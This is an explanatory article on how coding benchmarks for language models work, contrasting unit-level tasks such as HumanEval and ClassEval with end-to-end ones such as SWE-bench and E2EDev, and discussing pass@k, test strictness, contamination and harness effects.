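# Unit-level and end-to-end benchmarks of AI code generation: what each can and cannot show

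## What unit-level and end-to-end benchmarks measure

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks used to measure how well a language model writes software. Most well-known benchmarks run the model's code against a set of tests in a clean environment and score it on the results. A unit-level benchmark asks for one small, separately testable piece of code, usually a function, as HumanEval does with its 164 short Python problems. An end-to-end benchmark asks for a finished piece of work and judges it as a whole. That work may be a change to a repository (the collection of files that makes up a software project), as in SWE-bench, or a complete program, as in ProgramBench.

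Scores can vary widely with the size of the coding task. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models rewrite parts of 58 open-source projects. The best methods produced correct code for 71.7% of single functions, 76.7% of single files and 31.0% of whole repositories. These results don't show that models can write the parts of a program but not the whole, because size was not the only thing that varied. The benchmark tested coding agents on files and repositories but not on functions. The 31% also partly reflects build failures and a rule that every test must pass, since the repositories that built successfully usually passed most of their tests.

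### From task to verdict

An invented command-line expense tracker can serve as an example. The user gives it a text file with lines such as `2026-03-14 lunch 12.50 EUR`, and it prints what they spent each month in dollars. A parser reads the lines, a currency converter changes the amounts to dollars, and a report writer adds them up and prints the totals.

To turn the tracker into a benchmark task, someone writes a description of what the model should produce and a set of tests that the model never sees. An automated test sets up a known situation, calls the code with a known input and checks the result (Bender, *Testing Overview*). One test for the tracker might put the lunch line in a file, fix the exchange rate at 1.10 dollars per euro, run the program and check that the total for March is $13.75.

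Before any model attempts a task, the benchmark's makers can run the tests on a reference solution, which is code they know to be correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this because it proves that the task is solvable and that the grading works. The model's code must then pass the same tests. Some benchmarks don't run the model's code and instead compare its text with the reference solution. As Yang and colleagues point out, this penalises code that does the same thing but is written differently, and it gives little evidence that the code would build.

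Changes to an existing project need two groups of tests. Suppose the tracker handles euros but crashes on yen, and the task is to fix that. A fail-to-pass test enters a yen expense, which fails on the old code and must pass on the new. A pass-to-pass test runs the euro lunch again. It passed before the change and must still pass afterwards, so it can catch a fix that breaks something else. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected real changes from the code-hosting site GitHub and kept only those with at least one fail-to-pass test.

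### Two meanings of "unit-level"

"Unit-level" can describe how much code the model must write or how much of the program each test exercises. The two vary independently, but people easily confuse them because a task that asks for one function usually comes with tests of that function.

| The model writes | Each test exercises | Version for the expense tracker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | That function | Write the converter; the tests call it with an amount and a currency | HumanEval |
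| A change to a repository | Often a single function or class | Add yen to the existing tracker; the tests call the converter directly | SWE-bench |
| A whole program | The finished program, from outside | Write the tracker from nothing; the tests run it and read its report | ProgramBench |

Repository-change tasks are hard to classify because the model does end-to-end work, but much of the checking is done with unit-level tests. Other benchmarks mix the two levels more explicitly. *RealBench* (2026) requires the model to generate whole repositories, then grades them with tests of single functions, single methods and entire classes. *PolyCodeEval* does roughly the reverse with its smallest tasks. The model writes one function, and Yang and colleagues put it back into the full repository, build the project and run the tests there.

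Whole-program tests depend least on how the code is organised. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) checks only what an outside observer could see, such as the printed output, the files a program creates and the exit code (the number it returns when it finishes). A model can use a different programming language from the original and still pass.

It is clearest, then, to keep "unit-level benchmark" for the size of the task and "unit test" for the reach of the test.

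### Unit, integration and behavioural tests

Software engineers drew this distinction long before language models wrote code. In Bender's account of Google's practice, a unit test checks the logic of a small piece of code, such as a class or method. An integration test checks how a few components work together, such as a server and its database, and an end-to-end test checks the whole system. Tests are classified by the code they are meant to validate, which can be less than the code they run. For example, a test of the tracker's report writer may well also run the converter. As a rough guide, Google aims for 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests, largely because unit tests run quickly and make failures easy to diagnose.

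A unit test makes a fault easier to locate, as the tracker's parser shows. Suppose the parser returns amounts in whole cents, so that 12.50 becomes 1250, but wrongly stops reading a number at the first comma. A unit test that calls it on `2026-03-20 hotel 1,250.00 EUR` should get 125000 but gets 100. The developer then knows which function to open and has an input that reproduces the problem. A behavioural test, which runs the finished program or uses its public interface and ignores the internal organisation, would also catch the fault if it included a large enough expense. But it would show only that the March total was $1,373.90 too low, and the fault could be in the parser, the converter or the report writer.

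Even with the comma fixed, the program gives the wrong price for lunch. The converter is specified to take an amount in euros, so `convert(12.50, "EUR")` returns 13.75, as its unit test requires. The parser also passes its unit test by returning 1250 for the lunch line. When the program runs, the parser hands 1250 to the converter, which treats it as euros, and lunch comes out at $1,375.00. Both functions match their own descriptions, but the parser returns cents and the converter expects euros. No test of either function alone can expose this mismatch.

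In *Larger Testing*, Graves explains that human engineers writing a unit test often replace a neighbouring component with a stand-in that reflects their own beliefs about the component, which may be wrong. Unit tests also miss configuration faults, which Graves names as the leading cause of Google's major outages. Larger tests come closer to real use, but they are slower and more often "flaky", meaning that they fail at random.

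Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an end-to-end score shows that something failed but not what to fix. They would keep end-to-end scores, which they agree reflect real usage, and add measurements of the components, just as software engineers use both unit and integration tests.

The terms "unit" and "end-to-end", borrowed from software testing, are less precise than they sound. In *What Types of Automated Tests do Developers Write?* (Ivanković, Rimanić and colleagues, 2025), three developers, each with more than a decade of experience, independently sorted a sample of 100 test targets at Google into types such as unit test and integration test. They agreed so rarely that they stopped after discussing just under a quarter of the targets. One thought an integration test had to check the protocol between components, while another thought it only had to execute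 several components in the same test. JUnit is a "unit-testing framework", yet many of the JUnit tests in the Closure Compiler project run the whole compiler from end to end. When a benchmark's makers say they use unit tests, it is worth checking what those tests call.

### Accepting wrong code and rejecting right code

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) explains that weak tests can inflate scores by accepting wrong code, and that strict tests can lower them by rejecting correct code.

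Suppose every test file for the tracker contains only euros. A program that applies the euro rate to every amount, whatever its currency, would pass, but it would convert a 1,000-yen lunch to $1,100. A low-coverage test suite like this one checks too little of what the task requested. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a real case where a patch (a set of edits to existing code) broke the handling of an explicitly chosen sort order. The fail-to-pass test used only the default order, and the patch passed every test.

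A hidden test can also reject correct code. Suppose a model writes a flawless tracker and names its conversion function `to_dollars`. The hidden test begins by importing `convert_currency`, the name in the reference solution, so Python stops with an error before the test has compared any amounts. The test is overly strict because it requires a function name that the task description never specified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents the same problem in a task about the code-checking tool pylint, where the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the problem description does not mention.

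Engineers at Google call a test brittle if it breaks when someone renames a method, even though no user could notice the difference, and they advise colleagues to test through the public interface instead. Benchmarks acquire overly strict tests partly because many of the tests come from pull requests, the proposed changes that developers submit to a project for review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that developers write such tests to validate one specific change, not to define a standard that any solution could meet. This does little harm in the original project, since the person writing the test knows the function names.

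Testing a program from outside reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a behavioural test still depends on how the program is started and where it puts its output. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which a task description could ask for a script without saying where to save it, even though the tests checked only one location. In *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details can matter by asking GPT-5.2 to write a library for hiding messages inside other files and grading it with black-box tests. It scored 0.17 when given only the requirement, and 0.67 when also given the expected module and entry-point names. When they inspected the failures, they found that most of the improvement came from names that now matched. They tested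 only one model on one project, so the size of the increase may not generalise.

Tests that accept wrong programs are easier to find than tests that reject correct ones. As Aggarwal and Hu observe, a wrong program that passes proves that the tests are weak. A program that fails may be wrong, or it may be correct but rejected by the tests, so someone has to compare it with the task's ordinary English description and decide whether it meets that description.

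### The agent harness and contamination

The agent harness can affect a benchmark score regardless of the tests' quality. A harness, also called a scaffold, is software that gives a model tools and instructions and lets it work in a loop, opening files, running commands and trying again after an error. End-to-end tasks usually need one. Anthropic says that an evaluation of an agent measures the harness and the model together. Gorinova and colleagues list nine entries from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard that all use Claude Opus 4.6, with success rates from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness. The stated margins of error are at most about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the spread.

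Contamination is a model's exposure in training to a benchmark's tasks or solutions. OpenAI compares it to letting students see the questions and answers before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who saw nothing. Public code makes contamination hard to prevent, and contamination can give a model an advantage on overly strict tests. If the original tracker were on GitHub, a model that had trained on it might recall the name `convert_currency` and pass a test that correct code using another name would fail. OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen a problem were more likely to solve it, because they had information missing from the description.

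### Three questions to ask of a benchmark

Interpreting a coding score requires knowing what a failure means, how the separate results combine into one number, and where the tests are wrong.

A failed unit test can usually be traced to one function, but a failed end-to-end task may be caused by any part of the program, the harness, or the task itself. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails all of many attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

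A model's score can depend heavily on how a benchmark combines test results. Suppose the tracker has 20 hidden tests and a model's version passes 19. Its test pass rate, the share of individual tests passed, is 95%. SWE-bench instead uses the resolved rate, the share of tasks on which every required test passes, so the tracker would count as unresolved. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that this rule gives the same mark to a partial fix, a fix that breaks another feature, and an attempt that never yields a valid patch.

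Partial credit recognizes near misses, but it can also hide serious faults. Yang and colleagues report test pass rates for *ProgramBench* but warn that they are meaningful only for comparing models, since a single failed test can imply a fundamental flaw. For example, suppose an expense tracker confuses cents with euros. If 19 of its 20 tests check that it rejects badly formatted lines and the other checks a total, it could score 95% while getting every amount wrong.

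## HumanEval: single functions checked by unit tests

HumanEval is the standard example of a unit-level benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it along with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Each of the 164 Python problems gives the model a signature, which is the first line of a function and fixes its name and inputs. It also gives a docstring, which describes in English what the function should do, often with examples. The model writes the body, and an attempt counts as correct only if it passes every unit test for that problem, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

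One of the easier problems is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. The largest version of Codex had a 90% chance of solving it in one attempt. Its chance was 17% on a problem where the function must return the sum of the odd numbers at even positions in a list. In a third problem, the prompt includes a function that scrambles a string by rotating each group of three characters, and the model must write the function that unscrambles it. Codex solved this problem about once in 200 attempts.

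Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on code from 54 million GitHub repositories, which contained solutions to many published exercises. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3, a general language model, solved none.

### How pass@k works

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a correct function on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. The usual HumanEval measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem and calculated pass@k from the number that passed, because making only k attempts and checking whether any pass gives results that vary a lot from run to run.

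Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and 3 of them pass. To find pass@5, imagine drawing 5 of the 10 attempts at random. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible draws. A draw contains no correct attempt only if all 5 come from the 7 that failed, and there are C(7, 5) = 21 such draws. The chance of drawing only failures is 21/252, or 8.3%, so pass@5 is 91.7%. For n attempts of which c pass, the same reasoning gives:

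pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

When k is 1, the formula gives c/n, or 30% in the example. When fewer than k attempts failed, every draw includes a success, so the formula gives 100%.

Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass@k directly from the observed pass rate gives answers that are too low on average. For the 30% pass rate, this shortcut gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83.2%. To see the error in a smaller case, suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, so its true pass@2 is 75%. If we estimate pass@2 from two attempts, both fail a quarter of the time, exactly one passes half of the time, and both pass a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in those three cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for the correct average of 75%.

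Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@100 scores. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem on half of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at pass@100 the first still scores 50% and the second scores almost 100%. The first model is more useful to someone who needs to know which problems it can handle, and the second to someone who can check many attempts and keep one that works.

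Most users don't have a ready-made set of tests, so they can't check attempts the way HumanEval does. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of using an oracle with access to the tests to pick the best of k attempts. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick from 100. When the researchers instead picked the attempt with the highest average probability according to the model, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from 100 attempts therefore depended on having the tests.

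### More tests, lower scores

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) asked how many of these passes came from correct code. They built EvalPlus, which adds tests to an existing benchmark, and used it to extend HumanEval into HumanEval+.

EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests, and asks it for inputs that might expose mistakes. This produces about 30 inputs per problem. A program then makes small changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it has about 1,000 more. For roughly half of the problems, the researchers also wrote explicit rules about which inputs are valid, so that a function would not fail for mishandling an input it was never meant to receive. Finally, EvalPlus runs the reference solution and the model's function on every input and compares their outputs.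 The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764. (The 9.6 is higher than the original paper's 7.7 partly because a few problems test large numbers of random inputs.)

The original tests missed a bug in ChatGPT's solution to problem 58, which asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The function found the right elements and sorted them, but then converted the result to a set, a Python collection that doesn't preserve order. The original tests had answers such as 2, 3, 4, which happen to come out of a set in order. HumanEval+ added a test in which both lists are 6, 8, 1. The answer should be 1, 6, 8, but the set comes out as 8, 1, 6.

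Nearly every model scored lower on HumanEval+ than on HumanEval. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4 dropped from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%. The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues cut HumanEval+ to about 16 tests per problem, keeping those that had caught other models' mistakes, and GPT-4 still scored only 78.0%. When they kept just enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, almost as high as on the original benchmark. A test can run a faulty line of code without using an input that exposes the fault.

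The evidence that the extra tests changed the rankings is weaker. Liu and colleagues report that two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, were no better than ChatGPT on HumanEval but beat it on HumanEval+. WizardCoder's lead on HumanEval+ was 64.6% to 63.4%, or two problems out of 164, and it appeared only when each model gave its single most likely answer. When the models sampled their answers at random, ChatGPT beat WizardCoder on both versions, and Phind was already ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval. The reversal is clearer for CodeLlama-34B. On HumanEval, it trailed ChatGPT by 17 points at pass@1 but led by 95.0% to 94.0% at pass@100. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT led at pass@100 too, by 91.1% to 89.4%.

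Liu and colleagues also found 18 defects in the reference solutions, equivalent to 11% of the problems, and rewrote all the solutions before using them to evaluate other code. In one function for checking whether a date is valid, a missing pair of brackets caused the 31st of every month to be rejected. None of the original tests included such a date. A test that did, with its expected answer taken from the reference solution, would have failed every model that wrote the function correctly.

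### Where frontier models stand

These scores are now out of date. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on the harder HumanEval+, with five attempts at each problem. All eight averaged between 90.7% and 95.2%, a range of about seven problems, and even the top and bottom models had overlapping margins of error. The same models scored between 19.3% and 66.5% on the paper's own benchmark of business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Those tasks require different skills, but the results show that models with almost identical HumanEval+ scores can differ greatly on other tasks.

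A benchmark in this condition is "saturated". Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as the point where the top models score close to the highest level observed and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. They name HumanEval as an example. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 showed high or very high saturation, and the most consistent predictors were age and a small number of test items. HumanEval is both old and small. Because it has only 164 problems, a gap between scores of 91% and 95% could easily be chance, although comparing two models problem by problem can detect somewhat smaller differences.

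The few remaining failures are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra solved 155 of the 164 problems on all five attempts. Its average implies that it succeeded in only two of its 45 attempts at the other nine. As Anthropic's advice suggests, the problems themselves may be flawed.

Repeated attempts still reveal some differences between models. In Li and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 93.9% and GPT-5.6-sol averaged 93.3%, but GPT-5.4 solved only 88.4% of the problems on all five attempts, while GPT-5.6-sol solved 92.7%. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that transcripts of correctly solved problems also contain information about a model's ability that the scores no longer show, though predictions based on them can fail when a new model works very differently from earlier ones.

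HumanEval is saturated, but a unit-level benchmark can still separate frontier models if its functions are hard enough. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on functions for finite element analysis, which engineers use to simulate physical systems by dividing them into small pieces. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied for the highest reported single-attempt score, 82.4%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 51.8%. Astra had an estimated 93.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 68.8% chance of succeeding all three times.

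### What a failed function reveals

A failed unit test points to one short function, so a researcher can usually read all of the code and work out what went wrong. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, one attempt at each of 865 function-writing tasks from four benchmarks. All six models failed the same 114 tasks. Only one of these came from HumanEval, two from MBPP (a similar collection of basic Python problems), 35 from LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems) and 76 from the hard subset of BigCodeBench (tasks that rely on software libraries).

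The researchers then read the failed code and found four patterns. The counts add up to more than 114 because a task could show several patterns.

| Failure pattern | Tasks | What happened in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | 67 | A sales forecast didn't allow for trends that change direction |
| Wrong type of problem | 45 | Models solved a familiar bracket puzzle instead of the one in the prompt |
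| Formatting mistake | 42 | Models returned digits without the required quotation marks |
| Mishandled edge case | 29 | Models converted the files in a folder but ignored its subfolders |

The bracket puzzle is the HumanEval task, in which a function must determine whether a string of square brackets contains a complete pair nested inside another. All six models adapted the standard method for checking whether brackets balance, and their code returned "true" as soon as it detected what looked like nesting. Code like this would accept `[[]`, where the outer bracket never closes. This explanation of the failure is more useful than the score because it suggests that the models adapted a solution to a common exercise without accounting for how this one differed.

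Some of the 114 failures reflect problems with the benchmarks, but the study doesn't establish how many. The 42 formatting mistakes include cases where the algorithm was right but a strict test rejected its output. Such a failure is still the model's mistake if the task stated the format clearly. Sharifloo and colleagues attribute many of the BigCodeBench failures, without giving a count, to vague descriptions combined with overly specific tests, such as tests that expected particular column names in a file.

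Vague tasks may even have favoured a weaker model. Llama-3.3-70B had the most failures on HumanEval and MBPP but the fewest on the hard BigCodeBench tasks. One of those tasks involved a range of network addresses. Claude Sonnet 4 skipped two addresses that networks conventionally reserve, while Llama included every address, as the prompt literally requested, and passed. (Tests that reject correct code are a much larger issue in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.)

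### Sorting failures by severity

In *CODE2BENCH*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a severity scale to the usual pass-or-fail mark. They collected functions that developers had added to GitHub after May 2025, later than the training cutoff of every model they tested, and generated about 500 tests for each. They kept a function only if its tests ran every branch of the original code.

The lowest level on their scale is code that won't compile or run because of a syntax error. The next two levels are code that crashes and code that runs but gives the wrong answer on every test. Four levels of partial success follow, from under 20% of tests passed to "near-perfect", which means at least 98% but not all. Only code that passes every test counts towards the main score.

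The most common failure on Python functions that needed no outside libraries was code that ran but failed every test. Crashes became a leading problem on functions that used libraries, which suggests that the generated code took the right approach but misused the libraries' commands. Both kinds of failure were much less common in Java. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Java's strict rules about data types help models avoid errors. Differences between the tasks may also explain the result, since the Java functions were shorter and had fewer branches than the standalone Python ones.

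On the standalone Python functions, 6.9% of the models' attempts passed nearly all the tests but not every one. Zhang and colleagues argue that a benchmark with few tests would have counted these as successes. A rough calculation supports this, since a function that passes 98% of the possible tests has about an 85% chance of passing eight chosen at random. But people who write tests by hand often aim for unusual inputs, so their tests would probably catch more of these faults than random ones would.

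Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97% on HumanEval but only 40.1% on the standalone Python functions. Zhang and colleagues take the gap as strong evidence that HumanEval scores partly reflect memorised problems. Contamination plausibly contributed, but the new functions were also almost three times as long and had far more tests. A model's function also had to match the original's output on every generated input, so correct code could fail where the description left the behaviour open. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

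### What unit tasks are good for, and what they leave out

Unit-level benchmarks are cheap to run. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika et al., 2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs $0.004 per HumanEval problem and $1.19 per SWE-bench Verified task. At those rates, a full run costs about 66 cents on HumanEval and $595 on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. HumanEval also requires little more than access to the model, while SWE-bench Verified requires a working software environment for each task.

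The grading is reproducible. Li and colleagues regraded 3,280 programs on a new system and got the same verdict on every one. But the models' answers vary between runs, so GPT-4o-mini solved 137 problems in its first run and 140 in its second.

The harness also makes little difference. Giving the eight models a tool for running Python code and telling them to test their work changed their average scores by between −1.0 and +1.7 points, far less than the differences between harnesses on Terminal-Bench. The harness can still cause a failure on a simple task. In a separate check, GPT-3.5-Turbo failed two HumanEval+ problems because it called a reporting tool instead of returning its code.

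Small tasks can help predict performance on large ones. Song and colleagues selected 100 questions from 19 inexpensive benchmarks to estimate models' scores on four agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The average error was under 4 percentage points, and the method identified the better of two models about 85% of the time. But the study covered only 14 models, and the researchers chose questions on which models' results correlated with known agent scores. The questions tested planning, tool use and other skills as well as coding. The result supports using a carefully chosen mixture of small tasks to forecast agent scores cheaply, but it doesn't show that a high HumanEval score predicts the ability to maintain a repository.

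Song and colleagues also list the skills each benchmark requires. HumanEval and SWE-bench Verified both require following instructions, writing code, reasoning and checking the result. Only SWE-bench Verified requires planning, searching through code, combining information from long documents, using tools and recovering from errors.

For example, a HumanEval-style prompt for the expense tracker might provide the line `def convert(amount, currency)` and explain that the function takes an amount in euros and returns dollars. Whoever wrote that prompt has already decided that the program needs a separate converter, what information it receives and which units it uses. The model doesn't have to choose a design or deal with the consequences of a bad one. It also doesn't have to find where to make a change, because there is only one function to write.

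A single-function problem is also a weak test of how well a model combines several steps. In 2021, Chen and colleagues tested this ability in Codex with prompts built from simple text operations, such as converting a string to lowercase or removing every third character. Each extra operation cut Codex's pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three. Later benchmarks such as ClassEval test groups of functions that depend on one another.

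A benchmark can take its functions from real software and still leave out the code around them. Zhang and colleagues collected functions from hundreds of active projects but kept only those that could run alone or with common libraries. This excluded functions that depended on other parts of their own project, so a model never had to learn how the existing code worked before adding to it.

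## ClassEval and its successors: the same models on functions, classes and projects

A score on single functions would be more useful if it predicted how well a model handles larger work. One way to check is to give the same models tasks of different sizes and see whether those that write the best functions also write the best classes and programs.

In *ClassEval*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind. A class is code that combines data, stored in "fields", with the functions that work on the data, called "methods". One ClassEval task is to write a class for a vending machine. Its fields hold the stock and the customer's balance, and its methods include inserting a coin, selling an item and restocking. The methods depend on one another, since a customer can buy an item only if the coin method has recorded the money correctly.

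In ClassEval, the model receives a skeleton of the class, with the name, inputs and description of every method but none of the code. As in HumanEval, the model doesn't decide how to divide up the work. The 100 tasks contain 412 methods in total and took about 500 person-hours to write. About 76% of the methods use a field or call another method in the class. In HumanEval, 157 of the 164 functions depend on nothing outside themselves, and the other seven need only a library.

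ClassEval checks each class with method-level and class-level tests. For a vending machine class, a method-level test of buying a drink sets the stock to ten Cokes and the balance to $1.25 directly in the fields, calls the purchase method, and checks that the balance is zero and nine Cokes remain. A class-level test inserts a coin, buys a Coke, restocks the machine and displays the stock, checking the result at each step. A method counts as correct if it passes all its method-level tests, while a class must pass every test of both kinds. The method-level tests don't fully isolate each method, since about a quarter of the methods call another method in the same class and can fail because of its bugs.

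### Three scores for the same models

Du and colleagues tested 11 models, all long out of date. The table shows results for five of them, with one attempt per task. The HumanEval scores come from earlier work by other researchers.

| Model | HumanEval functions | ClassEval methods | ClassEval classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.4% | 62.5% | 37.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.9% | 52.5% | 27.0% |
| WizardCoder | 59.8% | 35.5% | 11.0% |
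| Instruct-StarCoder | 34.1% | 23.4% | 10.0% |
| SantaCoder | 14.6% | 27.3% | 10.0% |

GPT-4's score falls by 23 points between the first two columns, even though both count single pieces of code. Du and colleagues suggest that code is harder to write when it depends on other code. All the models did best on methods that called no other method in the class, which supports this explanation. But the tasks and tests also differ between the two benchmarks, so dependence may not explain the whole drop.

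The fall from 62.5% to 37.0% occurs partly because one wrong method makes the whole class wrong. If each method had a 62.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about 15% of four-method classes would be entirely correct. GPT-4 did much better than that, which suggests that its mistakes were concentrated in certain classes. A gap between method and class scores therefore does not by itself show that a model struggles to make methods work together.

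The same problem affects *ClassEval-Pro*, a more recent benchmark in which Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 300 longer classes of about nine methods each. The best model, Qwen3-480B, got 84.2% of the methods right but only 45.6% of the classes. The researchers attribute the gap to poor coordination between methods. Yet if methods failed independently at that rate, only about 21% of nine-method classes would be correct.

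Their analysis of 500 failed classes gives the coordination explanation some support. In 38.0% of cases, the main fault was a broken dependency, such as a method that required an extra input the rest of the class didn't supply. But 56.2% were logic errors, such as failing to refuse access to an offline user, and a model could make that mistake in a single function. Only 2.6% were cases where plausible methods didn't work together as a class. The sample included only classes in which at least one method worked, so it doesn't represent all failures. Language models wrote the tests and the reference solutions, so the benchmark itself may contain errors.

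### Writing a class all at once or in pieces

Du and colleagues had each model write each class in three ways: all at once, one method after another while seeing the earlier code, or each method separately. In the third case, the model saw the names and inputs of the other methods but not their code, and the researchers assembled the methods into a class. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did best when they wrote the whole class at once. The other models did better one method at a time, perhaps because they made poor use of long prompts.

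On ClassEval-Pro, all five models did worst when they wrote each method separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's class score fell from 44.7% to 1.3% and its method score from 80.5% to 8.0%, so the failures went well beyond a few methods that didn't fit together. This version of the approach was harsher than the original because the model wrote each method without any information about the others.

The choice of approach also changed the rankings. GPT-5.1 ranked last, with 27.9%, when the models wrote whole classes at once, but second, with 17.7%, when they wrote the parts separately. It scored 37.3% when it started with the methods that depended least on the others. A class score therefore depends partly on the procedure used to run the model, as an agent's score does.

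### Classes from real projects

Du and colleagues wrote their own tasks and left out networking, graphical interfaces and other work that depends heavily on its environment. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, on 400 classes that developers had written for real open-source Python projects. Half came from an older dataset that AI developers often use for training, and half from repositories created after March 2025, later than the models' known training cutoffs. The models received each class's skeleton and wrote the class in one go.

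The models passed between 84% and 88% of the tests on ClassEval, but only 25% to 34% on the real classes. These are test pass rates, so they can't be compared with GPT-4's 37%, which counts only classes that pass every test. Six of the seven models did about equally well on the older and newer classes, so familiarity with the older code seems to have helped little. However, the older dataset contains separate functions, and the models may never have seen the complete classes.

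The errors also differed. On ClassEval, 72% were failed assertions, which usually means that the code ran but gave the wrong result. On the real classes, 46% to 49% were AttributeErrors, where code asks an object for a field or method it doesn't have. Another 22% to 24% were TypeErrors, where code uses the wrong kind of value, such as text in place of a number. Both are natural mistakes in code built from interacting objects, but the study didn't test single functions, so it can't show that they appear only in classes. They aren't unique to real projects, since Du and colleagues found that they were the two most common errors in ClassEval solutions from the models they tested.

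The models didn't see the surrounding project, which probably explains some of the drop, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. One of the paper's examples is a class that works out which part of a website a visitor has requested. In the original code, one method just calls `get_domain()`, a function defined outside the class. The skeleton doesn't mention that function, so a human programmer would also have to guess where the domain comes from. But the researchers also found a similar gap among classes with few links to other classes.

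The tests are another source of uncertainty. The researchers used Pynguin, a program that generates tests from existing code. Its tests covered 93% of the branches in ClassEval's code but only 59% in the real classes, although adjusting for coverage barely changed the gap in pass rates. They also didn't establish that the tests check what each class was meant to do. Removing every description from the skeletons lowered the models' average pass rates by at most 3.1 points. Perhaps the models could infer enough from the method names, or perhaps many tests depended on details missing from the descriptions, in which case some of the failures were unfair.

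### Real functions depend on other code

Even a single function can be hard to write if it belongs to a large project. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers for Coding?* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPOCOD, a benchmark of 980 functions from 11 popular Python projects that uses the developers' own tests to grade models' solutions. Of these functions, 50.8% require context from elsewhere in the repository. None of the ten models tested solved more than 30% of the functions on the first attempt.

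Du and colleagues cite a more extreme figure from an earlier study, which found that only 30% of methods in open-source projects were independent of other code. The two figures measure different things, and REPOCOD's functions aren't a random sample of all software, but both show that real functions depend on other code much more often than HumanEval's do. The low scores on REPOCOD also show that a task can be difficult without requiring much code, so "function-level ability" depends heavily on which functions a benchmark uses.

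### From functions to web applications

In *E2EDev*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the same models on HumanEval and on whole programs. Each of their benchmark's 46 tasks gives a detailed list of requirements for a small web application, such as a calculator or a playable piano. The tests open the finished application in a browser, click and type as a user would, and check what happens. The task description specifies a label for each important button or key so that the tests can find it.

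These tests can still miss faults. In the piano example, the step that should confirm that a key plays its sound checks nothing, so a silent piano could pass.

The researchers prompted each model directly and also ran it inside several agent frameworks, which organise the work into stages. One framework, MetaGPT, assigns copies of the model to roles such as product manager, architect and engineer. The project scores below are the average share of an application's requirements for which the code passed every test.

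| Model | HumanEval, direct | Projects, direct | HumanEval, MetaGPT | Projects, MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 46.0% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 44.8% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 89.6% | 43.3% | 82.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2% | 35.8% | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% | 22.4% | 30.5% | 0.0% |

The drop from 89.0% to 46.0% can't be attributed to size alone. HumanEval uses Python, while the applications use HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The scores also count different things, since the 46.0% is the share of requirements met rather than of applications completed.

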